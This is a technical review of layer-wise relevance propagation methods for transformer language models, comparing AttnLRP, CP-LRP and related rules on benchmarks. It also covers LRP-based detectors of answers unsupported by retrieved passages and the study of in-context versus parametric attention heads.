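Gradient×Input assigns 48% more relevance than it receives. The excess is 0.420, exactly twice the covariance between the attention logits and the values, which is 0.210.

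The passage's share of this head's output therefore depends on the rule, even though the head's computation is the same. With CP-LRP the share is 100%. With AttnLRP, "firefighter" receives 0.493 of the 0.881, or 56%, but the share rises to 90% if one leaves out the bias term and counts only the relevance that reached a token position. Anyone setting a threshold for calling an answer "grounded in the passage" would have to state the rule and denominator used. Deleting "York" would raise the output from 0.881 to 1, and neither LRP method shows this effect.

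The amount that AttnLRP assigns to the bias term also depends on how sharply the head attends. With attention logits of 6 and 0, the weight on "firefighter" rises to 0.998. The query and the key then receive less than 0.004 each, and the bias term absorbs 0.491, almost all of the half assigned to the attention weight. The rule therefore gives the query hardly any relevance when the head puts nearly all its weight on one word, as it presumably does when it copies an answer from a passage. Achtibat and colleagues recognize that a saturated softmax blocks relevance, but they point out that the value still receives its half, so the backward pass can continue.

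In a whole model, the query's 0.052 would continue from the position where the answer starts down through the layers, and could end up on the question, the template or the passage itself. One head is therefore not enough to work out how the choice of rule affects a full prompt.

### The 2024 tests

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods in two ways. To measure faithfulness, they had LLaMA 2-7B predict the next word in 4,000 randomly sampled Wikipedia articles from the first 512 tokens of each. They replaced the input token embeddings with zeros one by one and tracked the logit of the prediction, removing the most relevant tokens first in one run and the least relevant first in another. The score is the average gap between the two logit curves, so a faithful method should have a large positive score.

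AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. Averaged over all stages of removal, the logit was almost 11 units higher when the tokens that AttnLRP ranked lowest were removed first than when those it ranked highest were. The strongest competitor, which combines attention maps with gradients, scored 9.79, and a random ranking scored −0.07. On film reviews, with a classification layer added to the same model, AttnLRP scored 2.50 and CP-LRP 1.72. The researchers acknowledge that inputs with many blanked tokens are unlike anything in the model's training data. Measuring the gap between two orders of removal is meant to reduce the effect of this weakness.

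The other test, which is closer to retrieval, uses SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages in which people have marked the answers. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with about 47 billion parameters that uses only some 13 billion for each token, received a passage and a question and was told to answer briefly from the context. The test counted only questions the model answered correctly and checked whether the token with the most relevance was inside the marked answer.

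| Method | Mixtral 8x7B, top token in the answer | Flan-T5-XL, top token in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention maps with gradients | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP did best on Mixtral, but on Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model with about 3 billion parameters, it was only slightly ahead of CP-LRP. On Mixtral, AtMan, a method that suppresses the attention to one token at a time, scored higher than AttnLRP on the overlap between all tokens of positive relevance and the marked answer (0.83 against 0.72).

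Much of the large gap on Mixtral comes from outside the attention heads. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two vectors computed from the same input. Mixtral also has a router, which uses a softmax to choose and weight a few feed-forward layers for each token. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP throughout and switched to their own rules one type of layer at a time. For Mixtral, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the new attention rules, to 0.78 with the rule for gated layers, and to 0.96 with the rule for the router. For LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia, the first two changes raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49 and then to 10.93. Flan-T5-XL has no router, which is consistent with its small gain.

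Ali and colleagues never discussed gated layers or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by analogy and treated the gate as another constant. The 0.50 therefore reflects that extension as well as the original method, which makes the comparison somewhat less direct than it looks.

The test also assumes that the marked answer is the only evidence the model used. Achtibat and colleagues say this assumption is not entirely accurate but is good enough to show a trend. In one of their examples, Mixtral is asked which country Normandy is in, and the passage describes Normandy as a region in France. The test counts AttnLRP as correct because it gives the most relevance to "France", and CP-LRP as wrong because it gives the most to "Normandy". But Mixtral surely learned in training where Normandy is. If it answered from memory, "Normandy" might well deserve the most relevance,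 because that name triggered the memory. The test cannot detect this, so an accuracy of 0.96 shows that AttnLRP usually finds the answer in the passage, but not that the model took the answer from there.

### Relevance for heads and neurons

The backward pass assigns relevance to every component it passes through on its way to the tokens. At each addition to the residual stream, the epsilon rule divides the relevance between the stream's earlier contents and the new output of the attention heads or the feed-forward layer. A head's relevance is the amount that arrives at its output vector, summed over the vector's entries. To get a single number for the whole prompt, one also sums over token positions. The relevance of a neuron in a feed-forward layer is the amount that arrives at its activation.

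In the worked example, AttnLRP and CP-LRP both give the head a relevance of 0.881, because they differ only in how they propagate relevance below it. The choice of rule still affects comparisons between heads, since it determines how much relevance passes to the layers below. AttnLRP can also assign relevance to a head's query and key vectors, which CP-LRP leaves at zero.

Achtibat and colleagues used these internal scores to look for a stored fact. They gave Phi-1.5, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and it answered "Arctic". Nothing in the prompt contains this fact, so the answer had to come from parametric memory. One of the most relevant feed-forward neurons, in layer 17, responded most strongly to sentences about cold, and its output raised the scores of words such as "freezing" and "Arctic".

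They then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, found with a prompt about children and sugar. The model now placed ice bears in a candy store. Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness instead produced "desert". This shows that relevance can identify neurons with a recognizable effect on the output. The results are weaker evidence that the cold neuron was necessary for "Arctic", since strongly amplifying the candy neuron might have changed the answer by itself. The demonstration also covers only a few prompts.

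### A different ranking on GPT-2

A year later, some of the same researchers found that AttnLRP does not always perform best. Arras and colleagues designed a test in which grammar determines the correct evidence. They cut off about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences just before a verb. In an invented example, "The keys to the cabinet", the model must choose between "are" and "is". Every sentence has at least one misleading noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" here. They started the backward pass from the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and the subject should then have the most relevance.

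They also included ALTI-Logit, a 2023 successor to the method that Ferrando and colleagues used on translation models. It holds attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, and does not trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

| Model | Random | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
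| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | 27.7 | 86.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 27.7 | 88.5 | 82.3 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.1 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1 | 61.4 | 74.7 | 88.5 |

AttnLRP is clearly the best of the three methods on the Llama models but the worst on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. Gated feed-forward layers may account for part of it, because Llama has them and GPT-2 does not, and Achtibat and colleagues had found that their rule for gates helped. But gates can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on two BERT models without them. The Llama results are probably more useful for work on retrieved context, because most of the later experiments use models of that type. Still, nobody can yet predict which method will do better on a new architecture. The sentences tested also average only 11 tokens,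 far fewer than a prompt with a retrieved passage.

Another measure from Arras and colleagues uses the sign of the relevance. It counts a token as correctly classified if it belongs to the subject and has positive relevance, or lies outside the subject and has zero or negative relevance. Random scores achieve 50%. On the GPT-2 and Llama models, CP-LRP and AttnLRP achieved between 23% and 45%, so many words outside the subject must have had positive relevance. Arras and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in an assumption behind the measure, not in the attributions. Even so, positive relevance on a few passage tokens is weak evidence that an answer depended on them.

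The same work made AttnLRP easier to run. Arras and colleagues proved that its softmax rule is identical to Gradient×Input for that one step, and that a small change to the code for products produces the equal split. The program writes each product as the sum of two halves and marks one half as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the value. AttnLRP can then run as an ordinary gradient computation, like CP-LRP. In their timings, this was about 1.6 times as fast as the original software on Llama-3.2-1B and nearly twice as fast on BERT.

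### Relevance for positions

Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers add information about position. Older models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the attention logit depends on how far apart two tokens are. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier rules ignore this information. For instance, when position vectors are added at the input, they receive some of the relevance, and a method that reports only the embedding's share leaves it out.

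Their rules extend AttnLRP. The epsilon rule divides relevance between a position vector and the embedding. For rotations, the equal split gives the rotation half the relevance of each rotated query and key. This half is credited to the token's position in that layer and goes no further back. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance received by its embedding and by its position in every layer. Because negative relevance is discarded, the scores no longer sum to the logit.

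The improvements over AttnLRP on the language models were small. Bakish and colleagues restored tokens in order of relevance, much as in the 2022 tests, and averaged a measure of correct prediction (higher is better).

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
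| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

Surprisingly, relevance from positions alone does about as well as AttnLRP. How relevance is summed also seems to matter, since removing the separate, positive-only totals for each layer lowered the film-review score to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gain comes from positions and how much from discarding negative relevance. None of these tests compares a retrieved passage with stored memory. If the method became common, someone would have to decide whether relevance that a passage token gets from its position in the prompt should count as use of the passage's content.

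### Rules for operations instead of models

Software has also limited the use of these methods. The original AttnLRP library needs an adapted copy of each model it supports, and the list is short. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a system with rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It finds these operations in any model by following the computation graph, the record of operations that machine-learning software already keeps to compute gradients.

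That record lacks some of the numbers that LRP needs. To divide relevance between a and b after computing a + b, a rule needs both values. The gradient of an addition is 1 whatever the values are, so the software does not store them. When these values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the postponed steps. Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 text, image and audio models, and the rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' computation graphs. Llama-3.2-1B was among the models with full coverage.

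Rules with broad coverage can still misrepresent what a component contributed. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If one head adds 3 to the residual stream, another adds −1, and the sum of 2 has a relevance of 2, the epsilon rule gives the heads 3 and −1. The proposed rule gives them 1.5 and 0.5, so the head that reduced the sum appears to have increased it. Bach and colleagues warned about a formula of this kind in 2015. It would do the most harm where a retrieved passage contradicts the model's stored memory.

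Lee and Millan Arias tested accuracy on text with two models of fewer than a billion parameters, RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, and used the AttnLRP rules only for Flan-T5-large. On SQuAD v2, the most relevant token was inside the reference answer for 93.7% of the questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. Both models answer by marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage, so they can only give answers that the passage contains. Lee and Millan Arias offer no test for chat models, which can give answers that are not in the passage.

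## Token relevance as a test for answers that ignore the retrieved text, 2024 to 2026

A chat model with a passage in its prompt can still add details that the passage lacks, or contradict it. Researchers call such unsupported answers hallucinations. LRP4RAG, first posted in August 2024 and later revised, was apparently the first detector to use LRP to find them. It assumes that LRP should assign little relevance to the passage when the answer makes little use of it.

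### From relevance scores to a verdict

LRP4RAG runs a backward pass from every answer token and records how much relevance each context token receives. A 50-token answer and a 300-token context give a matrix of 15,000 scores. Pooling then combines the scores of neighbouring tokens into scores for words and sentences. After this step, the detector has two versions.

The classifier version condenses the matrix into a fixed-length list because answers and passages vary in length. A standard classifier then learns from the lists for answers already labelled as supported or unsupported.

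The model-checking version keeps the context sentences with the most relevance to the answer. A language model separately picks out the sentences that bear on the question. It then checks whether the two selections agree with each other and with the answer, and gives a verdict.

Both versions are slow. With Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, the backward pass that produces the explanation took 0.131 seconds per token, about three times as long as writing the answer, which took 0.045.

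The published rule for the products inside attention also omits the denominator that AttnLRP uses there, and without it conservation would generally fail. The omission may be only a misprint. If the software follows the printed rule, its scores are not shares of a logit, though a trained classifier could still find patterns in them.

### Accuracy on two datasets

The first dataset comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked every unsupported word. LRP4RAG used 989 answers from Llama-2-7B, 510 of which contained unsupported content, and 989 from Llama-2-13B, 399 of which did. The second dataset consists of 2,000 samples from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions and reference answers. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B generated new answers for these samples, and GPT-4 labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference.

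Unsupported answers in RAGTruth had a lower median relevance on the context than supported ones, consistent with the premise, but the two groups overlapped heavily. A simple threshold on relevance classified about 60% of the Llama-2-7B answers correctly, compared with 51.6% for labeling every answer unsupported.

The table compares accuracy in percent. The values marked "about" follow from the published precision and recall.

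| | RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for every answer | 51.6 | 59.7 | about 62 | about 62 |
| Asking a language model directly | 52.4 | 49.7 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| Best classifier on relevance | 69.2 | 69.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Model-checking version | 73.4 | about 72 | 77.2 | 76.2 |

The relevance scores clearly contained some useful signal on RAGTruth, but the 69.2% figure somewhat overstates it. That figure is the best of seven results from a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, and was obtained by condensing each matrix to 220 numbers. The other six lengths tried, all between 205 and 235, gave 65.9% to 68.7%. The same type of classifier reached only 63.6% on the 13B answers. A small recurrent network did best on those answers, but it detected only 47%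 of the unsupported ones. It had been the worst of four classifiers on the 7B answers, at 58.8%. Anyone using this version would probably have to choose and train a classifier again for each model.

Relevance on its own did worse on Dolly-15k, where the best classifiers barely beat giving every answer the same label. SEP, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's hidden vectors, reached 73.1% and 71.1% on the same answers. The hidden vectors therefore contained information separating good answers from bad ones in this dataset that the relevance scores mostly missed.

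### How much of the best result comes from relevance

The model-checking version did best on both datasets, but it relies on a language model's judgement as well as relevance. Its developers switched off one check at a time on the answers from Qwen2.5-3B.

| Checks used | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| Without comparing the two selections | 73.8% | 79.7% |
| Without comparing the relevance-selected sentences with the answer | 71.5% | 78.7% |
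| Without comparing the model-selected sentences with the answer | 70.2% | 77.5% |

(F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's positive verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds.)

Removing the only check that doesn't use relevance caused the largest loss, 7 points. Removing the two relevance-based checks one at a time caused losses of 3.4 and 5.7 points. These losses can't be added together, because the remaining checks may make up for part of what the missing one contributed. The published ablation never removes both relevance-based checks at once, which would leave the model to compare its own chosen sentences with the answer, so it is unclear how much LRP adds to a careful prompt.

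Some of the benefit may come from shortening the text, because a small model can check a few selected sentences more easily than a full passage. Qwen2.5-3B was right only 41.3% of the time when asked directly whether an answer was supported. Accuracy rose from 66.8% at the strictest setting to a peak of 77.2% when the detector kept four times as much text, presumably because the strictest setting discarded sentences that the model needed.

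### Low relevance and memory

The LRP4RAG experiments compared relevance only with labels for whether an answer was good. They didn't measure memory, so they don't support the conclusion that an answer with little relevance on the passage came from memory. The developers could have tested this by asking the same questions closed-book, or by editing the passages to contradict what the models had learned.

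Those labels cover several kinds of failure. In one Dolly-15k example, the question asks what the Mauritius fody, a small bird, looks like. Qwen2.5-3B replied that it is a rare member of the weaver family, lives only on Mauritius and is on the United States' list of endangered species. All of this is in the passage, but none of it describes the bird's appearance, so the answer counts as a hallucination. LRP4RAG correctly flagged it because the relevance-selected sentences were mostly about the bird's endangered status, while the sentences that the model picked for the question described its plumage. The answer drew on the wrong part of the passage and need not have involved stored memory.

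The opposite error is also possible. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that an answer which matches the passage may still have come from memory. Such an answer would count as supported in RAGTruth, so a classifier trained on its labels learns to pass answers that agree with the text, wherever they came from.

None of the relevance missing from the retrieved text can go to the weights, so it must go elsewhere, such as to the question or to earlier words in the answer. A later detector offers some evidence about where it goes.

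### Selecting evidence with a relevance graph

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, start from the observation that many words in an answer are there for grammar. Words such as "the" and "which" depend mostly on the text just before them, even in a well-supported answer. Averaging over all tokens, as LRP4RAG does, dilutes the words that carry the content. Their detector, SIRG, therefore works with fragments of text, in five steps:

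1. Run AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, for every token of the answer.
2. Split the context into sentences and the answer into fragments at its line breaks, and keep only content words, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations.
3. For each answer fragment, average the relevance vectors of its content words. Score each earlier fragment or context sentence by the highest relevance among its own content words.
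4. Link the answer fragment to the highest-scoring sources. These links form the graph.
5. Give the text of the answer fragment and its sources to a small language model trained to judge whether two texts agree. If too many fragments fail, the whole answer counts as unsupported.

Taking the maximum in the third step keeps a long sentence from scoring low merely because most of its words are irrelevant. Suppose "boxer" has a relevance of 0.6 to an answer fragment, and five other content words in the same sentence have a relevance of 0.05 each. The sentence scores 0.6 by the maximum but about 0.14 by the average.

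SIRG uses LRP only to decide which text the final classifier reads. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of AlignScore, a model already trained on a large amount of data to compare texts. The main comparison includes no rival method that selects sentences for AlignScore another way, such as by similarity to the answer, so the value of choosing them by relevance remains uncertain. SIRG's results improved as the number of sources per fragment rose to 15. With that many sources, the selected text might include almost all of a short context, and the selection would then matter little.

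The table gives F1 in percent for the two detectors and for a program that assigns every answer the label being counted. The last column is an estimate for Dolly-15k.

| Answers | LRP4RAG, model-checking version | SIRG | Same label for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 73.5 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 75.9 | 81.8 | 74.7 |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 82.2 | about 77 |
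| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 89.7 | about 77 |

SIRG scored higher in all four cases, but by only half a point in one of them. F1 also depends on which label is treated as positive. On RAGTruth, the published figures fit the numbers of answers only if both detectors' scores treat supported answers as the positive class. Several other methods in the same comparison treat unsupported answers as positive, so their F1 scores can't be compared with these. The choice matters most for Llama-2-13B, where labelling every answer as supported would give an F1 of 74.7%. LRP4RAG's F1 of 75.9% is only 1.2 points higher, although its accuracy of about 72% is well above the 59.7% from giving every answer that same label.

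Hu and colleagues also report that, in their relevance heatmaps and graphs, unsupported fragments depended more on the answer's earlier text and less on the retrieved context. They conclude that the model produces content words in these fragments as it normally produces grammatical words, by continuing its own text. This fits the translation studies, where a smaller share of relevance for the source necessarily meant a larger share for the prefix. However, the evidence consists mainly of illustrated examples, and reliance on earlier text does not measure memory, because a model might continue its own sentence by recalling a fact or by choosing a phrase that merely sounds likely.

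In one SIRG example, an answer about sesame milk recommended grinding the seeds into a fine powder and mixing them with water, and cited the second of three passages. The human annotator noted that this might be correct but that the passages did not directly state it. SIRG traced the statement mainly to the first and third passages and to the answer's earlier text. A statement can therefore be unsupported by the retrieved context even when much of its relevance falls there. If the advice was correct, the model may well have learned it in training, but the relevance scores would not have shown that either.

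### Splitting a probability among seven sources

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the missing entry for memory. It divides the probability of each answer token among seven sources, one of which is the feed-forward layers. The other six are the question, the retrieved context, the earlier answer, the current token, the starting embedding and the final normalization layer. The method does not use LRP. It runs forward through the model, converts the residual stream into a probability for the chosen token before and after each component, and counts the change as that component's contribution.

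Suppose a single-layer model gives "boxer" a probability of 0.01 at the start, 0.11 after the attention heads, 0.41 after the feed-forward layer and 0.80 after the final normalization. The contributions are then 0.01, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.39, which add up to 0.80. Because each step begins where the last one ended, the contributions would add up to the final probability whatever the intermediate values were, so the exact total is no evidence that the probability has been divided correctly.

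Some features of the division look doubtful. The intermediate readings skip the final normalization, so the contribution assigned to that layer includes any distortion this causes. TPA also divides the attention contribution among the heads with a softmax over the amount each head adds to the token's logit. If one head adds 2 and another subtracts 1, they receive 95% and 5% of the 0.10, so the second head receives a positive share even though it lowers the logit. TPA then splits each head's share among the question, the context, the earlier answer and the current token in proportion to the head's attention weights, regardless of what the head copied from each position.

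The feed-forward share measures memory more closely than a heatmap over the prompt does, but imperfectly, since a feed-forward layer may also process information that attention heads have brought from the passage. Lu and colleagues add that a large feed-forward share is normal for words like "the" but suspicious for a name. They therefore average each of the seven contributions separately for 18 parts of speech and train a set of decision trees on the resulting 126 numbers per answer.

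The next table reports AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported answer as more suspect than a random supported one. A random ranking scores 0.5. The comparison methods differ from row to row, and the Dolly rows use a different set of answers from the LRP4RAG experiments.

| Answers | TPA | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.787 | 0.761 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.868 | 0.851 |
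| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.910 | 0.842 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.713 | 0.745 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.816 | 0.755 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.761 | 0.742 |

TPA did best in six of the eight cases. The comparison did not include LRP4RAG, and the two projects used different selections from RAGTruth, so these results do not show which is better. The labels for the Qwen3-8B row came from Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that agreed with human annotators on 82% of a comparison set. TPA is also fairly slow, since extracting the features took about 20 seconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor.

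Leaving out the final normalization layer's contribution lowered TPA's F1 by 5.8 points on Llama-3-8B. The context and feed-forward contributions were therefore not enough to identify unsupported answers, although they should have been if those were simply the answers in which memory overrode the context. The normalization layer has no obvious connection with either the retrieved context or stored memory, so TPA's accuracy partly depends on patterns that don't reveal where an answer came from.

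### Signals that change from model to model

When Lu and colleagues examined the trained detectors, they found that a large normalization share on numerals strongly indicated an unsupported answer in Llama-2-7B, but was associated with supported answers in the closely related Llama-2-13B. A small context share on nouns was informative for Llama-2 and Mistral, whereas Llama-3-8B's detector relied more on prepositions. A fixed rule such as "little context relevance means unsupported" is therefore unlikely to transfer from one model to another without new labelled data.

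Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports a similar reversal for a method that uses only the text. The method scores how closely each sentence of an answer resembles the retrieved passages. Across 5,767 RAGTruth answers, supported answers from three Llama-2 models scored slightly higher than unsupported ones. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, the unsupported answers scored higher. Shen suggests that these models' errors stay close to the wording of the evidence, which would make them hard to detect by similarity.

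The effect is fragile, though. All six models followed the pattern at only one of five similarity thresholds, and the reversal disappeared at the two strictest. Within each group of models, the detector performed only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.524 and 0.509. The GPT results also depend on few errors, since only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 8.1% of GPT-3.5's were unsupported. TPA's reversal is probably the better evidence because it comes from a working detector.

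Other detectors are much steadier. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that splits a model's internal vectors into many separate features and looks for those that accompany unsupported text. Its AUC was above 0.80 on RAGTruth and Dolly with both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.

However, a detector can score well on these datasets for trivial reasons. RAGTruth includes summaries and descriptions of structured data as well as answers to questions. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), 86% of Llama-2-7B's descriptions of data contained something unsupported, and a naive classifier reached an AUC of 0.71 on that model's answers. Several of the established methods in TPA's comparison did no better than about 0.72. A detector tested on all three tasks could score much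 better just by recognizing the task. LRP4RAG avoided this problem on RAGTruth by using only answers to questions.

Performance also depends on the kind of error and the length of the context. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on four datasets. Their F1 was above 0.8 on HaluEval, where the errors are deliberately generated, but below 0.7 on errors that models made naturally while answering from retrieved text. On the study's own dataset, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower for contexts of more than 5,000 characters than for short ones. Many real prompts with several retrieved documents are longer than 5,000 characters.

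A detector can even do well without access to the model that wrote the answer. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) runs the finished answer through a separate open model and classifies it from that model's activations. With Gemma-2-9B as the separate model, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.85 for all six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers, including GPT-4, whose weights are not public. Gemma's activations can reflect whether the answer fits the passage, but not whether GPT-4 used the passage or its memory, and for these datasets the fit is apparently enough. The same accuracy from a relevance-based detector would therefore not show that relevance can separate the two sources.

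## Attention heads that serve the context and heads that serve memory, 2025

The detectors of unsupported answers had no labels for where an answer came from. Kahardipraja and colleagues compared two situations in which the source is fairly clear. When the model is given a counterfactual passage, the planted answer almost certainly comes from the text, and when there is no passage, a correct answer has to come from memory. They used AttnLRP to find in-context heads, which have much more relevance when there is a passage, and parametric heads, which have much more when there is none.

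Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns no relevance to weights, but analyzing attention heads partly avoids this problem. When the model answers "boxer" from stored knowledge, some component must raise that word's logit, and the backward pass can assign some of the relevance to that component.

Kahardipraja and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on the simpler approach of looking at where each head attends. Attention weights may not reflect what the output depends on, and many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, which obscures the rest of the pattern.

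### Scoring a head

A head's score is its relevance over the whole prompt, leaving out negative values:

R(h, y) = sum over positions i and entries k of max(relevance of zᵢₖ, 0)

Here zᵢₖ is entry k of the output of head h at position i, and y is the answer whose logit the backward pass starts from. The difference score compares the two situations:

D(h) = average R(h, planted answer) with a counterfactual passage − average R(h, true answer) with no passage

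The closed-book average includes only questions the model answers correctly, because a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model recalled a stored fact.

Suppose head A's output vector has two entries, and only two positions matter in the prompt where Tyson is a firefighter. The relevances are 0.30 and −0.10 at the first position and 0.50 and 0.20 at the second. The net relevance is 0.90, but the score leaves out the negative value, so it is 1.00. The table adds invented averages for two other heads.

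| | Open-book score | Closed-book score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.00 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| Head B | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Head C | 2.50 | 2.40 | +0.10 |

Head A ranks as an in-context head and head B as a parametric head. Head C has more relevance than either of them in both situations, but it ranks in the middle and gets neither label. The labels therefore reflect how a head's relevance differs between the two situations, and an unlabeled head may still matter a great deal.

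Kahardipraja and colleagues ranked all the heads in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B, by difference score. In each model, they classified the 100 highest-scoring heads as in-context heads and the 100 lowest-scoring as parametric heads. Each group is about 10% of the 1,024 heads in Llama or Mistral and 15% of the 672 in Gemma. The cutoff of 100 is a choice, since the scores vary continuously. Computing the scores took about eight hours, but the researchers reused the same lists for all later prompts.

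### Switching the heads off

Kahardipraja and colleagues tested the two groups of heads by ablation. They set a head's attention weights to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream, and measured how far recall fell. They removed in-context heads when the prompt contained a passage and parametric heads when it did not. They tested the heads they had found on NQ-Swap both on that dataset and on 7,785 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which have answers from the web.

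Removing 20 heads lowered Llama's recall by 13.9% to 63.8%, depending on the dataset and the type of prompt. Removing 100 lowered it by 44.3% to 68.7%. Removing randomly chosen heads made hardly any difference. Recall also fell on TriviaQA, so the ranking was not just fitted to the NQ-Swap questions, but this is a fairly mild test because both datasets consist of short factual questions. Mistral and Gemma showed the same general pattern.

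The main comparison was with Wu and colleagues' method, which uses attention weights to find heads that attend most strongly to a token in the text just as the model is about to write that token. Removing 20 in-context heads hurt Llama's performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen this way. However, *DySCO* (2026) notes that such copying heads typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads, which would be at most 51 in Llama. If so, about half of the 100 were weak examples, and the ratio of 20 to 100 exaggerates the advantage of relevance. Relevance still did better overall, probably because the attention method finds only heads that copy, while answering a question also requires heads that process the question.

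With no passage, Llama correctly dated the song "Theme from A Summer Place" to 1959, but without its parametric heads it answered 1967. Asked who plays Timon in *The Lion King* on Broadway, it gave a wrong name before the ablation and said it had no information afterward. With both groups of heads removed, Llama could no longer find the name of a campaign's ambassador in a one-sentence passage.

### Which answer wins a conflict

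A loss of recall could simply mean that the model was damaged, so cases where removing heads makes a particular answer more common are more informative. Kahardipraja and colleagues gave the models counterfactual passages and removed one group of heads at a time. The models should give the true answer from memory more often without in-context heads, and the false answer from the passage more often without parametric heads. The table gives recall in percent.

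| | No heads removed | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True answer, in-context heads removed** | | | | |
| Llama | 9.5 | 24.1 | 35.1 | 16.9 |
| Mistral | 12.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Gemma | 13.3 | 27.7 | 20.3 | 9.2 |
| **Planted answer, parametric heads removed** | | | | |
| Llama | 68.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| Mistral | 67.6 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemma | 66.6 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

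Removing 20 in-context heads more than doubled recall of the true answer in all three models. General damage to a model would not raise recall like this, so the result is some of the best evidence that the ranking found heads that favour the passage. With 100 heads removed, Mistral's recall was 45.9%, nearly the same as its 46.3% with no passage.

The other two models did not get that far. Llama peaked at 35.1%, well below its closed-book recall of 51.6%, and then lost about 70% of the gain. Gemma peaked after 20 heads and ended below where it started. The heads further down the list must include some that these models also need for answering from memory.

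Removing parametric heads raised recall of the planted answer by at most 7 to 8 points. The models reached 86% to 88% when the passage was true, so interference from these heads explains only part of the failure to follow a false one. Removing 100 heads instead of 60 made Mistral worse, which suggests that some of its parametric heads help it read passages.

Recall of the true answer is an imperfect measure of memory, because an edited passage can contain traces of the original. One NQ-Swap passage names Jacques Cousteau as the writer of "Knockin' on Heaven's Door" but still mentions Dylan twice. A model that answered "Bob Dylan" might have taken at least the surname from the text.

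### Why closed-book answers need in-context heads

Removing parametric heads hardly affected answers that the model could find in a passage, but removing in-context heads noticeably lowered closed-book recall. This surprised Kahardipraja and colleagues, because a closed-book prompt has no passage for those heads to use.

A prompt without a passage still contains a question. Before the model can recall anything about Tyson's work, it has to determine which person the question names and that it asks for an occupation. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that many in-context heads do this. Such a head would be useful with or without a passage, but perhaps more so with one, because the question also determines what to look for in the text. The subtraction would then place the head among the in-context heads even if it took no information from the passage.

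The asymmetry makes sense on this account, because a passage containing the answer can replace the stored fact, but the model still has to read the question. The total relevance of the in-context heads is therefore a poor measure of how much a particular answer depends on the passage, since some of that relevance comes from reading the question and would also be present in a closed-book answer.

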